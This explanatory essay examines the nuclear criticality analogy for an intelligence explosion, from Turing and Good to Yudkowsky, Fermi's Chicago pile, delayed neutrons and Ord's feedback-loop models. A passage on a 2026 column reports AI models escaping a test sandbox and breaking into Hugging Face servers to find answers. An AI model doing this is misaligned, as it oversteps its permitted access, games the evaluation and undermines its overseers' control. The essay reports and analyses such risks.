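# The nuclear criticality analogy for an intelligence explosion and where it breaks down

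## What the analogy says and where it comes from

The nuclear criticality analogy compares the start of self-sustaining AI research to the moment a pile of uranium begins to sustain a chain reaction. People who use it reason that AI that helps build better AI will change little as long as each improvement leads, on average, to less than one further improvement, and that progress will run away once the average passes one. Alan Turing applied the idea of criticality to minds in 1950. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is known for arguing that advanced AI could kill everyone, turned it into an argument about self-improving AI between 2006 and 2013, and writers on AI still use the analogy.

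### Fission and the multiplication factor

A uranium-235 nucleus can split when a neutron strikes it, a process called fission. Fission releases energy and, on average, about 2.4 new neutrons. Some of these escape from the pile, and nuclei absorb others without splitting. The rest cause new fissions, which release more neutrons, and this repeating process is called a chain reaction.

Whether a chain reaction grows or dies out depends on the multiplication factor, k, which is the average number of fissions that each fission causes. If k is 0.9, 1,000 fissions cause 900 more, those cause 810, and after fifty generations about five are left. If k is 1.1, 1,000 fissions grow to about 117,000 after fifty generations. If k is exactly 1, the number stays constant. A pile is subcritical when k is below 1, critical when k equals 1 and supercritical when k is above 1, though writers on AI often use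 "critical" for any k of 1 or more.

Each fission works the same way whether k is below or above 1. Adding uranium raises k, because a neutron in a larger pile has more chances to hit a nucleus before it escapes. Inserting rods of a neutron absorber such as cadmium lowers k. The first pile to reach a k of 1 was Chicago Pile-1, which the physicist Enrico Fermi's team built in a squash court and took past criticality on 2 December 1942. *First nuclear reactor, explained*, from UChicago News, describes it as a 20-foot stack of graphite blocks studded with uranium.

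### The loop in AI research

In the analogy, the chain reaction corresponds to a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and the research produces better AI, which speeds up research further. An intelligence explosion is a rapid increase in AI capability driven by such a loop. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three versions of the loop, since AI can write better AI software, design better chips, and, together with robots, manufacture more chips.

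The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an explosion.

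In saying "unquestionably", Good leaves out how much of each gain carries over to the next generation. If each machine improves on its designer by half as much as the designer improved on the machine before it, every machine still builds a better one, as Good's argument requires, but the total gain never exceeds twice the first. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's term "proportionality thesis" for the assumption that an increase in a designer's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. The whole gain then carries over, which corresponds to k = 1 in the pile.

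### Turing's subcritical minds

Turing (1950) had asked about this quantity fifteen years before Good's paper, while answering Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. If she was right, an idea put into a machine should produce a response that dies out, like the note of a piano string after the hammer strikes. Turing also compared such a machine to an atomic pile of less than critical size. The idea corresponds to a neutron that enters the pile from outside and causes a disturbance that fades. But if the pile is large enough, the disturbance will very likely grow until it destroys the pile.

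Turing suggested that most human minds are subcritical, meaning that an idea presented to one produces on average "less than one idea in reply". A smallish proportion are supercritical and may respond to one idea with a whole theory of secondary and tertiary ideas. Animal minds seemed to him very definitely subcritical. He left open whether anyone could make a supercritical machine.

In Turing's version, ideas multiply, and a supercritical mind ends up with a theory rather than a better mind, so the analogy does not yet describe self-improvement. A subcritical pile still responds to every neutron, but each reaction dies out. Turing put little weight on the simile, and classed it among "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than convincing arguments.

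### Yudkowsky's versions

Yudkowsky's version of the analogy uses self-improvements where Turing's used ideas. It appears in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter he had drafted by 2006. The chapter retells Fermi's experiment to make a point about speed. Physicists needed years to build a working pile, but events inside it then ran at the pace of nuclear reactions, so the slow pace of AI research is no guide to the pace of a finished AI. The chapter also says that a self-improvement that triggers 0.9994 further self-improvements on average is very different from one that triggers 1.0006, and later versions of the analogy repeat these numbers. The second number was the k of Fermi's pile on its first critical run. The pile's behaviour changed even though the physicists had added material slowly and steadily.

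By Yudkowsky's figures, a generation in the Chicago pile lasted about a tenth of a second on average, so two minutes contain about 1,200 generations. Over that time, a reaction multiplied by 1.0006 each generation roughly doubles, and one multiplied by 0.9994 roughly halves. Over an hour, the first would grow more than a billionfold if nothing stopped it, and the second would almost vanish (leaving aside neutrons from outside). The contrast therefore becomes large only after many generations, and how long that takes depends on the length of each one.

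Yudkowsky gave several reasons for planning around a large jump. He thought a jump was quite likely, and he also called it the conservative assumption for safety. The second reason supports preparing for a jump but isn't evidence that one will happen.

The best-known statement of the analogy dates from November 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were debating in blog posts. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes three ways in which steady effort can produce sudden results. In a cascade, one development opens the way to a different one, as farming led to writing. An insight makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. In a cycle, the output of a repeatable process becomes its input. The nuclear pile is an example of a cycle, and its chain reaction became self-sustaining when the 57th layer of uranium and graphite was added. Someone who expected 57 layers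 to behave much like 56 would not have predicted this.

In the post, Yudkowsky calls the analogy to self-improving AI "inexact" and leaves it to the reader to work out. Fissions are all alike, he writes, but a programmer can't keep applying the same improvement to the same line of code and has to invent a new one each time. He therefore did not expect a self-improving AI to follow an almost perfectly smooth exponential at a calculable rate, as a uranium heap does. He noted that scientific discoveries are also so dissimilar that it is hard to find a common unit for counting how many it takes to produce another. To get around this, he proposed viewing the process coarsely enough to ignore the differences and asking what the AI's *average* multiplication factor is. That works only if improvements trigger one another with great regularity, and the post gives no evidence that they do.

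One commenter, Tyrrell, objected that the Fermi story established nothing Hanson would have disputed, and that if anyone in the debate resembled Fermi it was Hanson, who was making predictions from a model. Another thought Hanson's model was far looser than Fermi's, but agreed that Yudkowsky had not yet produced the mathematics to quantify the claim. This seems right about the 2008 post. The story shows that a smooth change in one number can produce an abrupt change in behaviour, but leaves open whether AI research has such a number.

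The 2013 report is more careful. In it Yudkowsky describes k as the "return on investment" for neutrons and asks about the corresponding returns when an AI puts its intelligence into becoming more intelligent. He sketches three cases:

- In the "intelligence fizzle", k is well below 1. Problems get exponentially harder, so *w* units of cognitive work buy only log(*w*) of improvement, and reinvesting the improvement adds almost nothing. With *w* at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first round yields 6.908, the second 6.915, and later rounds stay at 6.915.
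- In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it loosely has been for a world economy that has grown exponentially for decades. AI takes over a rising share of the work and growth speeds up by degrees. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, adding that Hanson had not confirmed it.
- In the "intelligence explosion", k is far above 1 even for prompt neutrons alone, meaning those that come out at the moment of fission rather than seconds or minutes later. The AI equivalent of a prompt neutron is a gain that an AI can reinvest at once, by rewriting its own software or getting hold of more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

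The explosion thus has a larger return than the combustion and a shorter wait for it. Yudkowsky also disclaims the inference that readers most often draw, warning in a footnote that he intends "no argument by analogy" and uses the pile only to explain a simple process before a complicated one. He adds that a capable AI, unlike uranium bricks, might do something like trying to push a control rod back out. And he did not think anyone knew enough about cognitive algorithms to announce, as Fermi could, which pull of the rod would be decisive.

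### Later uses

The argument then turned to what people would see beforehand. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had argued that very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI, so the world will already be changing fast when the latter arrives. In Yudkowsky and Christiano's *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"* (2021), Yudkowsky replied that such statements tend to be true in an unhelpful way. He agreed that there was an almost critical pile before the first critical one, "one hour earlier", and that people had built and tested nuclear systems before that, but those systems had produced little net power. He argued that a forerunner with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact.

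Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, returned to the pile in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement. In the supplement's *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, they write that below a multiplication of 100 percent there is only "a warm pile of bricks", and that a pile above that threshold behaves unlike any smaller pile anyone has tested. But they use the story mainly to argue that nobody understands AI even a fraction as well as Fermi understood his reactor. He ran it under a city with few visible precautions, and avoided disaster because he understood the process in advance.

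Elsewhere in the supplement, in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Yudkowsky and Soares extend the idea to a general "threshold effect". Their examples include the growth of the brain between chimpanzee-like ancestors and humans, a missing component such as long-term memory that makes everything else work once it is added, and AIs that build smarter AIs. Only the last resembles a chain reaction. A brain that becomes far more useful at three times the size has crossed a threshold, but this doesn't require each change to cause further ones. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that they don't know how far away any threshold is, and that their argument that AI would cause human extinction doesn't depend on a fast takeoff.

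As the term is used more loosely, it has less to do with the physics. In a July 2026 column, *Has AI Gone Critical*, Audrey Tang (2026), formerly Taiwan's digital minister, gives the accepted meaning as the moment when a model no longer needs humans to train a stronger successor, which then builds a stronger one still. Tang was responding to a demonstration in which an OpenAI model handled the post-training of a smaller model (the tuning that follows a main training run) on its own. But a large model that trains a smaller one has not made a stronger successor. Tang then places the critical point elsewhere. OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that its models, during a cybersecurity test, had escaped the sealed environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers. Tang argued that the line AI had really crossed was the one between keeping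 and breaking the rules that humans set for it. That may be the more urgent matter, but it involves nothing equivalent to the multiplication factor k.

A more technical usage involves a similar slip in meaning. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* reports that some analysts treat systems that can automate AI research as a "critical threshold" that would set off a runaway loop. Full automation takes humans out of the loop, but the loop may not grow, because each generation of machines could deliver smaller gains than the last.

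### Two nuclear discontinuities

In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, written for AI Impacts, a project that studies the course of AI development, Grace (2015) distinguished two abrupt changes in the history of nuclear technology. The analogy concerns the change in a single pile, which passes from nearly inert to extremely reactive as someone adds material to it. The other change was a jump in the power of explosives over a span of years. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as potent as TNT, and by 1960 about 5 million times.

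Grace finds that the behaviour of piles explains very little of the jump in the power of weapons, even though too little uranium cannot make even a weak bomb. Physicists discovered fission only in 1938, less than seven years before the first detonation. Even if the power of nuclear explosives had climbed smoothly over those years, each year's gain would have equalled about a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. Older explosives also ran on chain reactions. The jump came from switching from chemical to nuclear energy, two natural sources with very different scales and nothing in between, and Grace sees no obvious counterpart in AI.

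People conflate the chain reaction with the 4,500-fold leap that came with nuclear weapons in 1945. *Levels of AI Self-Improvement* reports that writers often liken self-improvement to the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon, and a reader who thinks of bombs will easily assume that AI will make a similar leap. The leap in 1945 is not evidence that AI will arrive abruptly.

### Four separate claims

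The remaining claim is about a single pile. As Grace plainly puts it, little happens until the material reaches critical mass, and then the reaction goes too fast for the people who assembled it to keep up. This claim and Yudkowsky and Soares's point about smaller heaps together make four propositions.

1. There is a threshold, below which improvements die out and above which they sustain themselves.
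2. Little is visible below the threshold.
3. Growth above it is fast.
4. Trends from below it are a poor guide to what follows.

The analogy suggests both a threshold and quiet below it, and either could hold without the other. The threshold needs something like a stable k, the average number of successors per improvement. Yudkowsky himself cautions that every improvement may have to be a new one, in which case k may drift as the easy ones run out. The sources of the analogy give mixed support to the idea of quiet below the threshold. Turing's subcritical pile responds to every neutron. In the 2008 post, Fermi's counters click faster each time he withdraws the rod a little, then settle at a new level, all before the pile goes critical. Yudkowsky's chapter has the reader imagine cars and ships that already ran on subcritical lumps of uranium before the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the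 chain reaction. He meant to convey how widespread the raw materials of AI are, but in his example uranium also has obvious effects below the threshold.

The speed of growth is also separate from whether k is above 1. The economy in the combustion case has a k above 1 but takes decades to grow. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the time each loop takes is pivotal, and that growth cannot approach infinity at a finite date unless that time rapidly approaches zero.

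The Chicago experiment supports the fourth proposition, about trends, only for an observer who extends a curve without knowing what produces it. Fermi had calculated that the pile would become critical between layers 56 and 57, and he announced beforehand which withdrawal of the control rod would make it critical.

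## How a chain reaction behaves below criticality

Fermi based his forecast on measurements of the unfinished pile, which was multiplying neutrons well before it could sustain a chain reaction. Any subcritical pile does this as long as it has a source, which is anything that keeps supplying it with neutrons. In Chicago the source was the uranium itself, because a few uranium nuclei split spontaneously.

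### Multiplying a steady source

Suppose that a source releases S neutrons in every generation, and that each batch of neutrons leaves k times as many successors in the next generation. The University of Idaho's *Neutron multiplication factor*, a textbook chapter, defines k by this ratio. At any moment the pile then holds the newest S neutrons from the source, kS descendants of the batch before, k²S descendants of the batch before that, and so on. The total is

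N = S(1 + k + k² + k³ + …)

Multiplying both sides by k moves every term one place along:

kN = S(k + k² + k³ + …)

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels everything except the first S. That leaves N(1 − k) = S, or

N = S / (1 − k)

Balancing losses against the source gives the same answer. N neutrons produce only kN in the next generation, so the pile loses (1 − k)N neutrons per generation while the source adds S. The level is steady when the loss equals S, which gives N = S/(1 − k).

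The factor 1/(1 − k) is the subcritical multiplication. The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Fundamentals Handbook Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory* (1993), a training manual for reactor staff, gives an example in which a source of 1,000 neutrons per second produces a level of 2,500 when k is 0.6 and 71,400 when k is 0.986. The table below gives the multiplication for rounder values of k. Its last column shows how many generations the pile needs to come within 1% of its final level after the source turns on.

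| k | Level, as a multiple of the source | Generations to come within 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,603 |

Raising k from 0 to 0.9 multiplies the neutron level by ten. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 does the same, though k increases by only 0.009. The level depends on how far k is from 1. Reactor engineers measure this distance as reactivity, ρ = (k − 1)/k, which is negative below criticality and zero at it. In another of the handbook's examples, an operator halves the distance by moving ρ from −0.010 to −0.005, which raises the count rate from 42 to 83 per second.

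Each time someone raises k a little, the neutron level climbs and then settles at a new value. It settles more slowly as k approaches 1 because old batches of neutrons take longer to die out. With k at 0.5, less than 1% of a batch is left after seven generations. With k at 0.999, falling that far takes 4,603 generations, or nearly eight minutes at the Chicago pile's average of a tenth of a second per generation. An operator who reads the counter too soon will record too low a level and think the pile is further from criticality than it is.

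At a k of exactly 1, batches never die out, so the level rises by S every generation. Above 1, each batch grows. But a pile just above the threshold at first behaves almost exactly like one just below it. A hundred generations after a source starts, the level is about 95 times the source if k is 0.999, 100 times if k is 1, and 105 times if k is 1.001. After 10,000 generations, the figures are 1,000, 10,000 and about 22 million.

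### The inverse multiplication plot

Near criticality the count rate rises too steeply to extend the curve by eye, but its reciprocal is much easier to work with. If M is the multiplication, then 1/M = 1 − k, which falls to zero as k reaches 1. Operators therefore plot the reciprocal of the count rate against the fuel added or the distance a control rod has been withdrawn, and extend the line to zero to predict the critical point. The handbook explains that they don't need to know the source strength, because they can divide the starting count rate by each later one.

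The handbook's example plot starts at 50 counts per second with the rod at its starting position. The count rate rises to 55 after two inches of withdrawal, 67 after four, 86 after six, 120 after eight, 192 after ten and 500 after twelve. Dividing 50 by each count rate, including the first, gives 1, 0.909, 0.746, 0.581, 0.417, 0.260 and 0.100. The plotted line reaches zero at about 13 inches.

A good forecast was possible long before the count rose sharply. By four inches the count had risen by only a third, but a line through the points at two and four inches reaches zero at about 13 inches. A line through the first two points reaches zero at 22 inches, so a forecast from those two readings alone would have put criticality nine inches too late.

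The Los Alamos paper *Fundamental-mode sources in approach-to-critical experiments* notes that the plot would ideally be a straight line but is usually a curve. If the curve is steep at first and then flattens, early forecasts underestimate the critical mass, which is an error on the safe side. The curve can also bend the other way, so that forecasts overestimate the critical mass and someone may add more fuel, believing it is still safe to do so.

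One cause is the position of the source. A neutron released in the middle of a pile is more likely to cause a fission than one released near the edge, so two sources of equal strength can produce different counts. The Los Alamos paper corrects for this with a factor, g*, the ratio of the real source's multiplication to that of an ideal source spread through the pile in the same pattern as the fissions. The measured reciprocal then follows (1 − k)/g* rather than 1 − k. If g* falls as fuel is added, the line stays high for too long and the forecast puts criticality too late.

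The detector's position can cause the same error. A counter right beside the source mostly registers neutrons straight from the source and hardly responds to those from fission until k is already high.

### Counting layers in Chicago

*Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes how Fermi's team monitored the neutron level in the pile as they built it. They placed a neutron counter in a slot low in the structure, and every night they left a piece of indium foil near the pile's centre. Neutrons make indium radioactive, so the foil's activity the next morning measured the neutron level. They added no artificial neutron source because the uranium's own neutrons were adequate.

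In *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard*, the physicist Herbert Anderson recalls that the crews read the counter at the end of every shift from the 15th layer on. Fermi used each day's figures to improve his estimate of how big the pile had to be.

The neutron count at the centre of a growing pile rises partly because there is more uranium around it to emit neutrons, and because fewer neutrons leak out. Fermi worked out that the count would grow as the square of the radius for a material that would have a k of exactly 1 in a pile of infinite size. He therefore plotted the square of the pile's effective radius divided by the count, instead of the plain reciprocal of the count. This value would stay constant for such a material, but for the real pile it fell steadily and reached zero at about layer 56.

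The table below gives some of his figures. The last column shows the forecast the team could have made at each row by extending a straight line through that reading and the one above it.

| Layer | Foil count per minute | Radius squared (cm²) divided by count | Layer at which the line reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | – |
| 25 | 148 | 270 | 48 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 50 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 53 |
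| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 56 |

Fermi's plot also curved, but in the safe direction. Straight-line forecasts from the early layers predicted that the pile would go critical with fewer layers than it actually needed, and they became more accurate as the pile grew.

The team had designed a sphere of about 75 layers. *The First Reactor* (1982), an official U.S. Department of Energy history that draws on interviews with the participants, reports that the counts pointed to a smaller critical size before the structure was half complete. Readings from the subcritical pile were thus a better guide to the threshold than the team's estimates from before construction.

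Well before layer 56, the crews inserted strips of cadmium to hold k down, and took them out once a day to measure. Anderson's night shift finished the 57th layer on the night of 1 December. He removed every strip but one and took a count, which showed that the pile would go critical without the last strip. Anderson admits he was greatly tempted to pull it, but Fermi had made him promise to lock all the rods in place and go to bed.

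### The afternoon of 2 December

The next day, Fermi's team approached criticality again, this time by withdrawing a control rod instead of adding layers. George Weil, a young physicist, moved the rod by hand. At 10:37 a.m., Fermi had him set it with 13 feet still inside the pile. The counters sped up, and Fermi pointed to the place on the graph where the trace would level off. A few minutes later it did. Weil drew the rod out another foot, then another six inches at 11:00, and moved it twice more before 11:30. According to the Department of Energy's account, Fermi correctly predicted every movement of the instruments.

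At 11:35, as the neutron count was rising again, an automatic safety rod slammed into the pile, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch. The rod's trigger level was too low, so the pile had reached it while still subcritical.

At 2:50 that afternoon Weil withdrew the rod another foot, which nearly jammed the counters and drove the pen off the graph paper. The team had to change the scale, but the pile was still subcritical. At 3:20 withdrawing it another six inches produced another rise that levelled off. Then Fermi asked for one more foot and told Arthur Compton, the head of the project, that this time the trace would keep climbing. The original account gave the time as 3:25, but the accepted time is now 3:36.

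According to Anderson, Fermi compared the increase in neutrons at each step with what he had predicted from the step before, and used the difference to improve his next prediction. The predictions converged quickly, so by the last step he was quite certain of his prediction.

Fermi still did not announce success at once. The counters had sped up after every withdrawal that day, so another increase alone did not prove that the reaction was self-sustaining. After a subcritical step, the percentage growth per minute falls to zero, while after a supercritical one it settles at a constant value. Fermi calculated the rate of rise over a minute, then again about a minute later, and a third time three minutes after that. Once the rate had held steady, he closed his slide rule and said that the reaction was self-sustaining. Anderson remembers the clicks of the counter merging into a roar, but Fermi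 described the event less dramatically ten years later, writing that "no fuses burned, no lights flashed".

The pile crossed the critical point gradually. Fermi found that its response time in minutes was 230 divided by the distance, in centimetres, of one control strip from its critical position. With the strip one centimetre to either side, the pile took nearly four hours to settle or to grow appreciably. He attributed this slowness to delayed neutrons, the small share that come out seconds to minutes after a fission.

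### Whether the approach is quiet

If a subcritical pile contains a neutron source, a counter will show its approach to criticality, so the claim that little is visible below the threshold is wrong for the physics. Between layers 15 and 54, the count rate rose almost 300-fold while the pile remained subcritical. The contrast in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* between a k of 0.9994 and one of 1.0006 is real, but a pile at 0.9994 already multiplies its source nearly 1,700 times, so a counter would easily distinguish it from an inert pile.

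What the claim gets right is that most of the rise comes very late. It is possible to estimate the k of the unfinished pile from Fermi's figures, which give a critical radius of about 350 cm and a k of about 1.054 for a pile of infinite size. Leakage falls roughly with the square of the radius R, so

k ≈ 1.054 / (1 + 0.054 × (350/R)²)

This gives a k of about 0.75 at layer 15, 0.90 at layer 25 and between 0.98 and 0.99 at layer 45. These values are rough because the formula treats the pile as uniform, when it was a patchwork of materials. Over the nine layers after layer 45, the foil count rose about ninefold, from 1,360 to 12,400, while k rose by less than 0.02.

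Extrapolating from the raw count is therefore misleading. Someone who drew a straight line through the counts at layers 45 and 51 would have expected about 5,900 at layer 54, and someone who assumed constant percentage growth would have expected about 7,900. Both estimates would have been far too low, and neither method would have shown that the count has no upper limit two layers later. Fermi's plot used the same readings to find the critical layer. He needed to know that the count is inversely proportional to the distance to the threshold, but he did not need to know k or the strength of the source.

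A pile can also approach criticality without a detectable signal. If the neutron source S is zero, then S/(1 − k) is zero for every k below 1, so a counter reads zero whether k is 0.5 or 0.999. A pile with no source could pass the threshold without warning, and the chain reaction would start with the first stray neutron. The warning requires both a source and a counter, which matters for anyone who hopes for similar warning signs in AI.

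A pile also produces little useful power as it approaches criticality. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a pile below the threshold as merely warm. Even that overstates the heat in Fermi's pile. By the conversion in his report, the chain reaction at layer 54 was producing about three thousandths of a watt, spread through more than 400 tons of graphite and uranium.

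Power did not mark the threshold either. The first self-sustaining run ended at about half a watt, less than a torch bulb uses. On 12 December the team ran the pile at about 200 watts, but went no higher because radiation outside the building had to stay well below the level they considered tolerable.

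## How fast growth runs above the threshold

A chain reaction grows when k is above 1, and how fast it grows depends on both k and the generation time. If a generation lasts T seconds, the neutron level changes by a factor of k every T seconds. Reactor engineers usually express the speed as the reactor period, the time in which power grows by a factor of e (about 2.718). When k is only slightly above 1, the period is close to T/(k − 1). The doubling time is about 0.69 times the period.

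### Prompt and delayed neutrons

Most fission neutrons are prompt, and in a reactor that slows them with graphite or heavy water, they take about a millisecond to cause the next fission. *CANDU Fundamentals* (2004), a training text for Canada's heavy-water reactors, uses a value of 0.001 seconds. If all the neutrons in Chicago Pile-1 had been this quick, a k of 1.0006 would have given it a period of 0.001/0.0006, or 1.7 seconds. Its power would have doubled every 1.2 seconds and grown by a factor of about four million billion in a minute, too fast for anyone to control by moving a rod by hand.

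Delayed neutrons made the pile far slower. They come from unstable fragments of split nuclei, which emit a neutron some time after the fission. DOE's *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)* (1993), a part of the Department of Energy's training handbook, sorts these emitters into six groups with half-lives from 0.23 to 55.6 seconds. For uranium-235 they supply a share d of 0.65% of all fission neutrons. Lecture notes from BYU, a university in Utah, put their average delay at about 12.8 seconds. The average generation time is then

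0.001 + 0.0065 × 12.8 ≈ 0.084 seconds

This is the "tenth of a second" in Yudkowsky's account. Only about one neutron in 150 is delayed, but these neutrons account for almost 99% of the average generation time.

The period formula is easier to understand if one counts emitters instead of neutrons. With k at 1.0006, the prompt neutrons alone multiply by 1.0006 × 0.9935, or 0.994, in each generation, so every chain of prompt neutrons dies out. Over a few milliseconds, Fermi's critical pile therefore behaved like a subcritical one with the delayed neutrons as its source. Each delayed neutron started a dwindling chain of about 170 neutrons, which is 1/(d − ρ), where d is the share of neutrons that are delayed and ρ is the reactivity. Multiplying the chain's length by d gives the number of new emitters that each emitter led to, d/(d − ρ), or about 1.10.

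The number of emitters thus grew by about 10% in the time an average emitter took to decay. That time is 1/μ, where μ is the emitters' decay rate. Dividing it by the growth gives the period:

period ≈ (1/μ) / (d/(d − ρ) − 1) = (d − ρ)/(μρ)

DOE puts μ at about 0.08 per second when power is steady and 0.1 when it is rising. For the Chicago pile, where ρ was 0.0006, these values give periods of 123 and 98 seconds, and doubling times of 85 and 68 seconds. The period falls quickly as k rises. In the handbook's example, where k is 1.0025 and d is 0.0070, the period is 18 seconds.

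### Checking the first run

The formula agrees with measurements of the pile. With all the cadmium removed, Fermi found that the intensity doubled about every minute and that the relaxation time, which corresponds to the period, was about two minutes. His figures are rough, since a two-minute period means a doubling time of 83 seconds, but the calculated doubling times of 68 and 85 seconds are close to them.

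Writers on AI describe the pile as growing more slowly. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky writes that Fermi ran it for 28 minutes, with the intensity doubling every two minutes. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* adds that the radioactivity rose about 16,000-fold. The arithmetic is right, since 28 minutes allow 14 doublings, which multiply the starting level by 16,384.

By the formula, a doubling time of two minutes requires a k of only about 1.0004. Fermi's report gives 1.0006 for the pile with all its cadmium removed, but part of the control rod was probably still inside on 2 December, which could explain the difference. Alternatively, someone may have confused the relaxation time with the doubling time, as Smyth did in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official 1945 history of the bomb project.

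The 16,000-fold rise is harder to reconcile with other evidence, which makes a rise of a few hundredfold more likely. Atomic Archive's *The Curve is Exponential* puts the shutdown at 3:53 p.m., 28 minutes after 3:25, the time in the original account. If the pile went critical at the now accepted time of 3:36, it ran for only 17 minutes, and two-minute doublings would have raised its level about 360-fold. The power figures also fit a smaller rise. The run ended at about half a watt, so a 16,000-fold rise would have started from 30 millionths of a watt, but the pile was already producing nearly 100 times that much at layer 54, when it was still subcritical.

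Delayed neutrons also prolong the early stage in which piles just below and just above the threshold look alike. If each generation lasts 0.084 seconds, then ten seconds after the source turns on, a pile with a k of 0.9994 holds about 115 times its source, and a pile with a k of 1.0006 holds about 123 times. After two minutes, they hold 960 and 2,260 times the source. After 28 minutes, the subcritical pile has levelled off at 1,667 times the source, while the supercritical pile would have reached about 270 million times if nothing had stopped it.

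### Prompt criticality

As ρ approaches d, the period formula gives values close to zero and stops being accurate, because it ignores the time that prompt chains take. When ρ equals d, the prompt neutrons alone can sustain the chain, and the reactor is prompt critical. For uranium-235 this happens at a k of about 1.0065. Engineers call this amount of reactivity a dollar, so the Chicago pile had a reactivity of about nine cents.

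A fuller equation includes the prompt generation time, ℓ. If power grows at a rate ω, then

ρ = ℓω + dω/(ω + μ)

The table below gives doubling times from this equation, with d = 0.0065 and μ = 0.08 per second, for prompt generations of 1 millisecond and 0.06 milliseconds. The second value comes from an International Atomic Energy Agency training page.

| Reactivity ρ | Doubling time, ℓ = 1 ms | Doubling time, ℓ = 0.06 ms |
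|---|---|---|
| 0.0006 | 86 seconds | 85 seconds |
| 0.003 | 10.5 seconds | 10.1 seconds |
| 0.0065 (prompt critical) | 1.0 second | 0.24 seconds |
| 0.013 | 0.11 seconds | 0.006 seconds |

Well below prompt criticality, the speed of the prompt neutrons hardly matters. Making them 17 times faster shortens an 86-second doubling time by about a second, because the delayed neutrons still limit the growth rate. At twice the reactivity needed for prompt criticality, the same change makes growth about 17 times faster.

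In the IAEA example, a reactivity of 0.012 gives a period of five milliseconds. At that rate, power would grow by a factor of about 485 million in a tenth of a second, although real reactions shut themselves down before reaching that level.

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a pile explodes if it goes 0.65 percent beyond criticality. The margin is narrow, but growth speeds up continuously across it. The DOE handbook says that prompt criticality "does not signal a dramatic change" in how neutrons behave. The power of a graphite pile exactly at that point would double about once a second, which is fast enough to be dangerous. The handbook warns that a reactor is likely to be damaged if it even approaches prompt criticality. *CANDU Fundamentals* attributes the explosion at Chernobyl to this kind of rapid rise in power.

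The margin is narrow because so few neutrons are delayed, and its size depends on the fuel. For plutonium-239 it is only about 0.2%.

### AI feedback loops take time

The numbers from the Chicago pile mean little for AI without a generation time. If each generation of AI took six months, a quantity with a k of 1.0006 would take 578 years to double. To double every year, it would need a k of about 1.41.

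Many growth models of AI leave out the generation time. They make the rate of improvement depend on current capability, so each gain immediately contributes to the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord objects that real feedback loops run in steps, because someone must train a model or make a chip before it can help with further research.

The steps make a large difference when growth is fast. Suppose that capability A starts at 1 and improves at a rate of A² per year. With instant feedback, A reaches infinity after exactly one year. If each loop instead takes a year and adds A² at the end, A grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over the first five years. This eventually outpaces any exponential, but A is finite at every date because a finite number of finite steps cannot add up to infinity.

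AI companies may run many overlapping loops, so progress could be nearly continuous. Ord also considers a continuous model, in which today's rate of improvement depends on capability some fixed time ago. Capability can't reach infinity at a finite date in that model either, so the result comes from the delay and doesn't require distinct generations of AI.

A model with steps can still reach infinity if the steps keep getting shorter. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth loop and Aₙ the capability at its end. Ord proves that the model reaches infinity at a finite date exactly when two conditions hold:

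- The lengths T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … have a finite sum.
- Aₙ eventually exceeds every limit.

If the sum is infinite, only finitely many loops can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If Aₙ has an upper limit, even infinitely many loops can't take it past that limit. If the sum is finite and Aₙ has no upper limit, infinitely many loops finish by a finite date, and capability passes every finite level by then.

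Loops of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, take two years in total. Loops of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit.

Capability cannot reach infinity at a finite date if the loops shorten too slowly, however much it grows in each loop. Ord illustrates this with two extreme models, which also show that the theorem is little help in judging speed in practice. In the first, the nth loop takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2 to the power A. Starting from 1, A has more than 600 digits after about two years, but it never reaches infinity at a finite date. In the second, the nth loop takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This model reaches infinity after about 101 years, but after 13 years and a million loops, A has risen by only about 14. Over the next few years, the first model would therefore be the greater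 concern, even though it never reaches infinity.

### Why doubling time is no substitute

Researchers often track how long AI capability takes to double, partly because this is easier to measure than the length of a loop. But doubling time depends on both the length of a loop and how much each loop increases capability. For example, a one-second loop that doubles capability has the same doubling time as a two-second loop that quadruples it.

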